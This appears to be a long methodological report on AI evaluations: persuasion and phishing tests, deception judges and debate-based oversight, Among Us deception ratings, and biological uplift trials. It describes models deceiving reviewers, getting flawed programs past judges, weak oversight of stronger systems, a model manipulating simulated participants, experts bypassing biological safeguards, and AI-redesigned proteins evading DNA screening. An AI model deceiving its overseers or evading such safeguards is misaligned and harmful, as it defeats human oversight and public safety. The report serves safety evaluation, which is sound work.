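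Instructions can also change how easily a stand-in is persuaded. Prompts that gave GPT-4o-mini a trait such as low self-esteem cut its resistance on general-knowledge questions from 84% to 65%. Huang and colleagues caution that such prompts do not reproduce human states of mind.

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) uses models with invented personal backgrounds as both "convincers" and "skeptics". Roy would have preferred human skeptics but lacked the time and resources. In the thesis, Roy assumes that models approximate human beliefs because they learn from human writing. Roy measures how far the distribution of a skeptic's answers shifts, whereas Huang and colleagues count switches from a right answer to a wrong one. A model that becomes much less sure but keeps its answer would therefore look easy to persuade in Roy's test but hard to persuade in Huang's.

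Although learning from human writing is a reason to expect models to sound like people, it is only a weak reason to expect them to respond to persuasion as people do. The six models tested by Huang and colleagues all learned from large amounts of human writing, but their resistance ranged from 3.5% to 72%, so at most a few of them can match any given human audience. A simulated audience can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

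Repeating experiments already run on people with a stand-in model would give better evidence. The model's stated opinion should shift more when it starts out opposed. The shift should be about a quarter smaller after a warning of partisan bias, but a general warning should not reduce it. The model should also rank persuaders in the same order as people do. A model that passed these checks would be useful for cheaply screening many persuaders before a test on people. It would still need a separate check before being used to predict how many people a system would persuade.

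### Phishing tests

A phishing test lets testers observe behaviour directly, usually in people who haven't agreed to read the message. Recipients find the email among their other messages, aren't paid to read it, and can delete it. This makes the test more realistic than a paid conversation, provided the recipients don't expect to be tested. But testers generally need consent before studying older adults at home, and people who have agreed to receive fake emails may be on their guard.

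Even a click rate needs a careful definition. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 emails, the spam filter stops 600, 200 people open the message and 20 click on the link. The click rate is 2% of the emails sent, 5% of those delivered and 10% of those opened. The first figure measures success against the filter and the readers together, while the other two measure it against the readers alone. Clicking is only the first step towards harm, so testers should separately record how many people enter a password or make a payment, and how many report the email.

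Trained office staff and older adults at home differ in how suspicious they are and in the help they can get. An employee can forward a strange email to a security team, while a retired person may have only a relative to ask. If the employees receive a fake invoice and the older adults a fake bank alert, a difference in clicks may come from the emails, so testers should send each audience several emails with different premises. To measure the effect of training, they can train a random half of the staff at one firm and then send all the staff the same emails.

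An average click rate can also make a workplace look safer than it is, because an attacker may need only one password. Suppose training halves the click rate from 6% to 3%, and recipients decide independently. With 20 recipients, the chance that at least one clicks falls from 71% to 46%. With 200, it stays above 99%. In a large firm, training may do more good by encouraging people to report the email, because the security team can then delete it from other inboxes before others open it. A test that records only clicks would not measure that benefit.

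## Deception tests: choosing the judge

A phishing email works only if the reader believes it is genuine, so a phishing test is also a test of deception, with the reader as the judge. Unlike most people reading their email, the judge in a deception test is usually looking for lies. The model's score therefore depends on the judge's ability to detect lies as well as the model's ability to deceive.

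### Tendency and skill

A model's tendency to deceive is how often it tries to mislead someone when it has the chance, and its skill is how often those attempts work. Suppose models A and B each hold 100 conversations in which they sell a used car with a fault they know about. Model A hides the fault 40 times and fools 10 of those buyers, so its tendency is 40% and its skill is 25%. Model B hides the fault only 4 times but fools all 4 buyers. Model A deceived more people, but model B might be more dangerous if someone told it to lie every time.

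Testers can measure a model's tendency to deceive without a judge. They planted the fault and told the model about it, so they can count its attempts at deception in the transcripts, whether or not any buyer believed them. To measure the model's skill at deception, they need a judge for it to try to fool.

The transcripts still need a grader, who, unlike the judge, has the answer key. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), several AI graders scored the same stored conversations. With every grader, deception succeeded more often when the target was more trusting. But graders that agreed poorly with humans could give very different figures for how often deception succeeded and how often the target detected it. Agreement with humans is only a partial safeguard because graders can agree with one another and still be wrong, as *Confidently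 Deceptive* (2026) points out.

The opponent can also affect a model's tendency to deceive, since the model may lie less if it expects to be caught. Testers should record what the model believed about its audience. In many games and debates, testers tell the model to deceive, so these tests can measure only skill. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues) lets players choose whether to take a deceptive role, so it can measure both skill and tendency.

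### Hits and false alarms

A judge who calls everything a lie catches every lie. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, therefore counts two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of lies that the judge flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of honest statements that the judge flags. The judge's skill, or *sensitivity*, combines them:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

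The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge has a sensitivity of zero if they flag lies and honest statements at the same rate.

In the invented test where a model hides flaws in programs, suppose two reviewers each check 100 flawed programs and 100 honest ones.

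| | Careful reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Honest programs flagged | 10 | 50 |
| z(hit rate) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.3 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The two reviewers are not equally strong opponents, even though the model gets 30% of its flawed programs past each. The suspicious reviewer also rejects half of the good programs, which a company could not accept. If that reviewer could reject only 10% of good programs, the model would get about 78% of its flawed programs through.

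That calculation assumes that the judge's impressions of lies vary as much as its impressions of honest statements. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three language models that had to tell true statements from false ones and found it false for all three. With a spread like that of the study's chat-trained models, the suspicious reviewer would still catch about 40% of the flaws. Testers should therefore measure a judge at several levels of suspicion where possible, rather than rely on one pair of rates.

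A judge's level of suspicion can change a great deal while its skill hardly changes. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) tested language models on judging whether statements were lies, with guidance from different psychological theories. Average accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% whichever theory they used, but the share of statements they accepted as true ranged from 32% to 88%. The same liar would look unskilled against the most suspicious version and skilled against the most trusting one, although neither was much better than chance. *Represented but misread* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that pushing models towards one answer mainly moved their decision threshold. Because that threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model, a description of the opponent needs to include the prompt.

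The threshold should also depend on how common the judge expects deception to be. If half of all programs are flawed, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.8 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible will catch about 82% of the flawed ones. If only one program in 100 is flawed, the same reviewer should flag far fewer programs and will catch about 5% of the flawed ones. Many tests use equal numbers of lies and truths because this gives the most information for a given budget. A model's success rate on such a test can make it seem much worse at deception than it would be in a workplace where deception is rare and nobody expects it.

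### How well people do unaided

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies with 24,483 judges, who had to decide in real time whether strangers were lying. They had no training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they correctly classified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Those averages correspond to a sensitivity of only about 0.2. (The authors' own figure of roughly 0.40 is a different measure, which compares average accuracy with how much judges differ from one another.)

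*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) also reports that accuracy varies little between settings and that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies. Testers therefore have little to gain from searching for gifted judges. But judges in this research typically watched a short recording of a stranger and couldn't check anything. The 54% is a baseline for someone who can use only the statement and the speaker's manner, and it would be a poor estimate for an auditor with access to the accounts.

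People have done about as badly at detecting lies from AI. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), players questioned two AI agents about a fictional incident, such as an email breach, knowing that exactly one of them had permission to lie. They could ask each agent up to four questions, and they identified the agent with permission to lie in 56.6% of 415 completed games. Comparing two suspects is easier than judging one alone. After adjusting for that, the players' sensitivity was again about 0.2.

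The deceptive agent's answers tended to be shorter, vaguer and less helpful. A simple rule based on such features picked the liar 75.6% of the time, a sensitivity of about 1.0. The players saw the same text, so they had the evidence but didn't know what to look for. The rule would probably fail against a model told to write long, confident answers, so a test that uses it as the judge should let the model adapt.

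### What makes a judge stronger

A judge can improve by seeing more of the record. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained simple detectors on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it produces text. In a game where some players have to deceive the others, detectors trained on other material scored a deceptive output above an honest one more than 95% of the time. That corresponds to a sensitivity of at least 2.3, far above anything people achieved from words alone. This comparison may overstate how well the detectors recognize deception because, as the paper acknowledges, they may have picked up the model's assigned role instead. A judge with this access is also a poor stand-in for a customer, who sees only the reply.

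Time matters mainly because it lets judges use their other advantages. A judge with ten minutes may only have time to read a program, while one with a day can run it on hundreds of inputs. Doubling the time probably helps much less if the judge can only reread the same statement.

The clearest evidence on a judge's knowledge comes from experiments on *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can question the model. Both formats test deception because a model must sometimes argue for a false answer.

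*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the stories, but most of the judges could not.

| What the judge had | Model judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
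| The full story | 92.5% | At least 89% expected, from earlier research |

The judges without the story could check only whether each quotation appeared in the text, which a program marked for them. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, perhaps because each debater was already attacking the weak points in the other's case.

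The effect of a more persuasive model can depend on whether the judge hears from both sides. Khan and colleagues found that making lone consultants more persuasive reduced the judge's accuracy, but making debaters more persuasive increased it, because the debaters improved more at arguing for the truth than for the falsehood. On the same debates, stronger judges also produced a wider spread of persuasiveness ratings, so a tester with a weak judge might conclude that two models are equally persuasive when a stronger judge could tell them apart.

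Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, varied the judge's general ability, not just its access to a text. Four models of different strength judged debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine tasks. When only the debaters had the article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone. In subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better alone. A judge apparently needs some ability of its own to benefit from hearing an argument.

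Neither experiment gives a reliable upper limit on a model's skill at deception. The developers had trained these models to be honest, which may have made them bad at arguing for wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful.

### What newer judges have changed

Those judges are long out of date, but judging debates is still not easy for better models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve coding and logic problems and defend its answers to a weaker judge, with or without a critic. The critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge did much less checking of its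 own after the critic responded.

The explanation is still tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but before using a model as a judge, testers can check whether it verifies what it reads or merely summarises it. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that varied the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system in four games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

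Extra rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the judges in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues or those by Elasky and colleagues. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found a benefit when the debaters learned from the judge's decisions during training. With one more rebuttal, a deliberately weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge. Models may need training to make good use of a longer debate.

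Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate than the human judges, both before and after reading a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the model's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, makes people sound like the stronger judges because it describes only how the judgments changed.

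The human and model judges also differed at the start, because about half the people held a mistaken belief about the topic. When Carro and colleagues gave half of the model judges a mistaken belief too, GPT-4o improved by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but three other leading models showed no significant change. The better-supported conclusion is that the benefit depends on the judge.

The judge's prior beliefs had a much larger effect than the debates. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, chose the false answer after about 7% of debates when its instructions included a correct belief about the topic, and after 92% when they included a mistaken one. The judge model and the debaters' ability were the same in both cases, so a tester who didn't report the judge's instructions could make the false side look either hopeless or almost unbeatable.

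Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3% accuracy. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve results. When three copies discussed a case, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone had a wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Discussion did improve accuracy on seven-judge panels drawn from five models, so a tester who wants a stronger panel should try mixing models before adding more judges.

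### Ratings from games

In the video game Among Us, a few secret impostors try to kill the other players, the crewmates, who meet to discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play 2,054 text-only games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave each model two chess-style ratings, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. A model's impostor rating rises more when it beats highly rated crewmates. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1, outperformed the others by a much larger margin as impostors than as crewmates.

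Such a rating has no fixed ceiling, so it can still separate models that would all score 100% on an ordinary test. But it only measures a model relative to the other players in the pool. If every model became equally better at lying and at catching lies, the ratings would stay the same, just as success rates can when AI attackers and defenders improve together. Adding many copies of one gullible model would favour the impostors that are good at fooling it. And since no humans played in the pool, we can't use a high rating to estimate how often the model would fool a person.

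Even within the pool, a model can win without deceiving well. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 8,718 games with 21 models and asked the crewmates whom they suspected before and after each discussion. Ratings based on wins correlated strongly with how well models detected impostors (0.81) but only weakly with how well impostors lowered suspicion of themselves (0.22). Successful impostors mostly won by killing efficiently and surviving. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a similar problem in the game Secret Mafia, where a model can rank highly because its opponents make errors.

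The rules also changed how strong the opposition was. When models played against copies of themselves, impostors won 6% to 8% of games with one impostor and 35% to 54% with two. Crewmates judged better in a structured discussion, where players had to give testimony before making accusations. Without it, their accuracy in voting out impostors fell by 21.6 percentage points.

Mirakhor concludes that larger models are better at detecting deception but not at deceiving, which is nearly the opposite of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found. The two studies used different models and rules, and Mirakhor measured changes in suspicion while Golechha and Garriga-Alonso counted wins. When models played against copies of themselves, crewmates grew more suspicious of the impostor during discussions, on average, whichever model was playing. Mirakhor takes this as evidence that none of the models deceived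 anyone. But suspicion of an impostor may rise in any discussion as players compare what they saw, and a skilled liar might only slow the rise. Testing this would require a comparison group of impostors who stay silent.

A rating would be a better guide to deception outside the pool if some of the opponents came from outside it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso hope to run trials with people. Even a few dozen groups of human crewmates, playing against impostors from across the range of ratings, could show whether the models that best fool other models also best fool people. Testers could also keep several of today's models as permanent crewmates, for the same reason they would keep an old AI defender.

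## Biological uplift tests: choosing the participants, the laboratory and the safeguards

The opponent in a biological test is mostly the difficulty of the work, along with safeguards such as filters on AI systems and the screening of DNA orders. A confident but wrong answer that might convince a debate judge won't keep cells alive in a dish. In hands-on tests, participants work with harmless organisms and materials that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones.

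An *uplift trial* compares two groups, or *arms*, on the same task. The AI arm can use an AI system, while the control arm usually has only the internet. Testers assign people to the arms at random because those who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Comparisons within the AI arm have the same problem. In its internal laboratory studies, the AI Security Institute found that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or keener people may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

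### Differences, ratios and odds

Testers can report uplift as a *difference* (the AI arm's success rate minus the control arm's) or as a *ratio* (the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's). Some papers instead give an *odds ratio*, which is the AI arm's odds of success divided by the control arm's. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. The three measures can rank the same results differently, as in these invented trials with 100 people in each arm.

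| Task | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1 succeeds | 4 succeed | 3 points | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Moderate | 40 succeed | 60 succeed | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Easy | 90 succeed | 98 succeed | 8 points | 1.1 | 5.4 |

AI helps the most people on the moderate task, but the very hard task has the highest ratio and the easy task has the highest odds ratio. The very hard task's ratio of 4 depends on a single success in the control arm. With two successes there, the ratio would be 2, and with none it would be infinite. Even if AI made no difference, four or more of the five successes would fall in the AI arm about 18% of the time.

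A difference better shows how many more people would succeed. If 1,000 people tried each task, AI would add about 30 successes on the very hard task and 200 on the moderate one. A small difference isn't necessarily reassuring, since a single success at a dangerous task could be a disaster. Testers should publish the number of successes in each arm so readers can work out all three measures.

An odds ratio is particularly hard to interpret without those numbers. For example, in a study by the AI Security Institute, the odds ratio for protocol writing was 4.7 (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9), which could mean a rise from 1% to 4.5%, or from 50% to 82%.

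### From written questions to laboratory work

Written questions are usually the weakest opponent, because whoever wrote them has already done part of the work of solving the problem. For example, a question about a failed experiment describes the failure in the correct technical terms, whereas a beginner in a laboratory would first have to notice the failure and then work out how to describe it.

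In *planning exercises*, participants write a protocol or a plan and graders judge whether it could work. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a 2024 OpenAI study of 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy with GPT-4, and a RAND study from the same year found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI. Both tested models that are long out of date.

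Newer models do better at planning, though the result depends on what participants have to plan. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model in April 2026, describes two trials. One asked for a protocol for a virus whose recovery scientists had already described in published work. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control arm to 0.68 for the model working as an agent. Participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, versus 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

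In its other trial, Anthropic asked people with biology PhDs to construct scenarios for a catastrophe. No participant, with or without Mythos Preview, produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model on its own. Specialists could consistently construct largely feasible plans. The model was therefore useful for learning about published work but much less useful on an open-ended problem.

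The result of a planning exercise depends entirely on the grader, because no one carries out the plan and runs into practical problems such as a contaminated dish. The AI Security Institute has models grade protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It has also tried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check the grades. Without such a check, a planning exercise may partly measure how well a model writes plans that other models rate highly, whether or not the plans would work.

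In *computer-based tasks*, participants write code, analyse data or design something that a program can check. OpenAI's newer tests come closer to laboratory work without needing a laboratory. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. No people take part in either test, so they measure what a model can do alone, not uplift.

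*Hands-on work* is the hardest setting and the most expensive to test. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) asked employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a test protein, using either an AI model or only the internet. According to the paper, such studies can take months to plan and run, and untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. Working scientists use AI a great deal but also seem to get less help from it in the laboratory than in their other work, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall covers in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

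### Two trials from 2026

Two trials published in February 2026 seem to disagree about how much AI helps beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain in completing a sequence of laboratory tasks.

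| | Computer-based trial (Zhang and colleagues) | Hands-on trial (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices: 10 from non-scientific fields, 47 with technical backgrounds who could program | 153 novices, 81% of them undergraduates |
| Assignment | The 10 alternated between working with and without AI; each of the 47 did one or the other | At random, 77 with AI and 76 without |
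| Work | Eight sets of questions and coding tasks | Five laboratory tasks with harmless materials |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Control arm | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| AI systems | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others, with safeguards | The latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off |
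| Control result | About 5% of answers correct | 5 of 76 people (6.6%) completed the core sequence |
| AI result | Just over 17% correct | 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it |
| Uplift (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy by a factor of about 3.4. They write that it made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The gains varied widely between tasks. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on a test of practical virology questions, and from 16.7% to 77.8% on one coding task. AI brought no gain on a long virology task, where the control arm scored 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%. Both arms had received the published paper behind that task, so controls did not have to search for the most useful source. The models' refusals and the accidental omission of part of the instructions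 also affected the task, and may help explain the lack of gain.

Two features of the trial may have made AI look more useful. Most of the participants who answered the written questions were paid hourly, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave the control arm little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question, while someone with AI could get a plausible answer with hardly any effort. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible, but some of their advantage may have come from having more time, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

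In the hands-on trial, participants had to learn to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the conditions as intentionally very challenging. They proved harder than the testers had planned. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence.

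With nine successes in total, the ratio is very uncertain, and its interval includes the forecast ratio of 2.25. The forecast difference of 15 points is not plausible, because a standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval from about 10 points in the control arm's favour to 7 points in the AI arm's favour. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to complete this work in eight weeks, but poor evidence on whether the models doubled a small chance of success.

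Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm, and the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates was not quite significant when Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, but it was significant when they excluded those people. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

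The AI arm also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that gets more people through an early step will tend to have more people at the next one. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

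### Why the results differ

Model version explains little of the gap between the trials, because both used models from about mid-2025, and the hands-on trial had slightly newer ones towards the end. Its participants also used models without safety filters, which should have increased uplift compared with the computer-based trial.

Part of the gap comes from what the two trials counted. Zhang and colleagues scored individual answers and coding tasks, while the main result of the hands-on trial required three successes by the same person. Comparing typical tasks is fairer and narrows the gap, with a factor of about 3.4 on the computer compared with 1.42 in the laboratory.

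The usual explanation for the rest is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people pick up by doing something and can't easily get from text. Participants in both arms of the hands-on trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But more than half of the control arm managed to grow cells, a task the trial's planners had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience.

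Wrong advice from the models was also a large obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the DNA task. Before assembling anything by hand, participants had to choose their materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the AI arm, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

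The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count. The 29 may have been better than the others at laboratory work, in which case 41% is too high for the whole group. Working out how much the bad advice reduced uplift also requires the same recount for the control arm, since people without AI choose wrong materials too.

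Elicitation was weak in both trials. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. In the computer trial, which required no laboratory skill, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%.

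A better-designed trial could separate these explanations by giving half of each arm a correct written plan and leaving the other half to work one out. If AI helped only the people without a plan, it would be contributing knowledge, but if it also helped those with one, it would be helping with the practical work. This design requires more participants, or easier tasks that more of them complete.

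Both results are also becoming dated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes mid-2025 models made, and that they cope better with poorly written questions. They expect newer trials could find more uplift. A senior member of the hands-on trial's team, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of focused work. Four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. The same writer proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide, and using the quicker tests for each new model in between.

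### Participants, equipment and time

Beginners have the most to learn from AI, but they may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university-level training may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and evaluate the replies. Experts may gain little on a routine task because most would succeed anyway. Replacing beginners with trained participants therefore tends to raise measured uplift on tasks that nearly all beginners fail, and lower it on tasks that trained people find easy.

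The hands-on trial admitted only people with two weeks or less of experience in the main techniques. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI, but they could test this only on the cell-growing task, and nearly all the participants had very little experience. The analysis therefore doesn't show what a trained biologist would have gained.

The choice of participants should depend on who might misuse the model. Anthropic's safety framework distinguishes between people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and moderately resourced teams backed by experts. A trial with novices provides some evidence about the threat from the first group, but very little about the threat from expert teams. In its post, METR calls for pilot studies with experts, but expects them to be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult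 to recruit, and original research has no established pass mark.

Training people to use AI should raise measured uplift, because novices on their own get less out of the models than they could. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour introduction before assigning them to an arm, but a malicious user with months to practise might do better than they did. Testers can't rely on participants to judge how much the AI helped. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that it was helping them, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped.

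Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory. Participants had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, but they didn't have to obtain anything from outside, set up the laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Supplying equipment makes the work easier for both arms. This raises measured uplift if almost nobody would otherwise succeed, and lowers it if the AI system would have been especially useful for the steps the testers took over. A supervisor who answers technical questions lowers measured uplift, because the control arm gets advice that only the AI arm would otherwise have. The staff in this trial provided safety training but no technical instruction.

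The strength of the opponent also depends on the pass mark. After the trial, the testers lowered the mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original value because they could give participants only small amounts of one material. They did so before they knew which results came from which arm, so they could not have chosen a mark to favour one arm. Still, the completion rate of about 6% depends on the pass mark as well as on the participants.

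A longer trial can find more uplift or less. Suppose everyone with AI finishes a task in week five and everyone without it finishes in week six. A trial that ends after five weeks would show an uplift of 100 percentage points, while one that ends after four or six weeks would show none. In the hands-on trial, eight weeks was probably too short for the hardest tasks, and participants could not study at home. A longer trial might have found more uplift on those tasks but less on growing cells, where the control arm could have caught up. Testers should record when each person succeeds so they can report uplift at several deadlines.

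### What the control arm may use

Uplift is measured against a control arm, so its size depends on what that arm can use. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with textbooks, 20% with the internet, 25% with the internet and an AI model from 2023, 35% with last year's model and 40% with a new one. The new model's uplift is then 30, 20, 15 or 5 percentage points.

Using last year's model as the baseline is the most lenient choice, and it measures what one more release adds. But if each new model adds 5 points to the one before, every annual trial will show a small uplift, even though the total reaches 25 points after five years. Anthropic avoids this by measuring uplift relative to the tools available in 2023. That baseline captures the accumulated change but overstates what any single release adds, because people who can't use the new model can use other recent ones. A three-arm trial,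 with one arm using an older model, could measure both.

Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for the control arm, including the AI summaries in search engines, and barred both arms from messaging people or posting questions on forums. Four of the 76 people in the control arm later reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Banning human help probably raises measured uplift, because AI helps people more when they have nobody to ask, so the result may overstate what AI would add for a person with a knowledgeable friend.

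### Filters on AI systems

Leaving a model's safety filters on makes the opponent stronger and should lower uplift, provided the filters work. In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations is too strong, because some participants may have had trouble without mentioning it, and the trial did not compare models with and without safeguards.

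Filters have also become harder to get around. The AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart and found a way past the biological safeguards of both. It took an expert 10 minutes with the first model and more than seven hours with the second. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. Uplift with filters on therefore depends on skill at getting around them, which has nothing to do with biology. A third arm using the same model with its filters on would show how much of the uplift the filters remove for a given group of people.

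### Screening DNA orders

The hands-on trial supplied all the materials, so it did not test the screening of DNA orders. Companies can update this automatic screening once someone finds a gap in it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues report finding such a gap and helping to close it. They used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and checked whether DNA suppliers' screening software would flag the results.

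Before the update, the software missed thousands of the redesigned sequences. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that virtually all of the sequences passed screening in a first test with four suppliers. The researchers then worked with screening providers to improve the software. In a second trial, it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

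The improvement is large, but it cannot be measured by subtracting one figure from the other, because the 97% covers only the most dangerous sequences in the second trial, while "virtually all" describes the smaller first test. The research was also done entirely on computers, so it is unclear how the redesigned proteins would behave in reality. Some of the sequences the software missed may not have worked anyway.

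The update changed the opponent while the AI design tools stayed the same. Anyone who tests a model against screening software therefore needs to record the software's version and date, just as someone running a hacking test needs to record the date of the latest patches. Scores on such tests don't necessarily rise with a model's general ability. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did worse on its screening test than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it was stronger overall.

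Like the judge in a deception test, screening software has a false alarm rate. If a supplier receives 10,000 harmless orders a month and the software flags 5% of them, staff must review 500 harmless orders. They might hurry through the reviews or raise the threshold for an alert, and either change could let through dangerous orders that would otherwise have been caught.

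## Turning results into a curve over opponent strength

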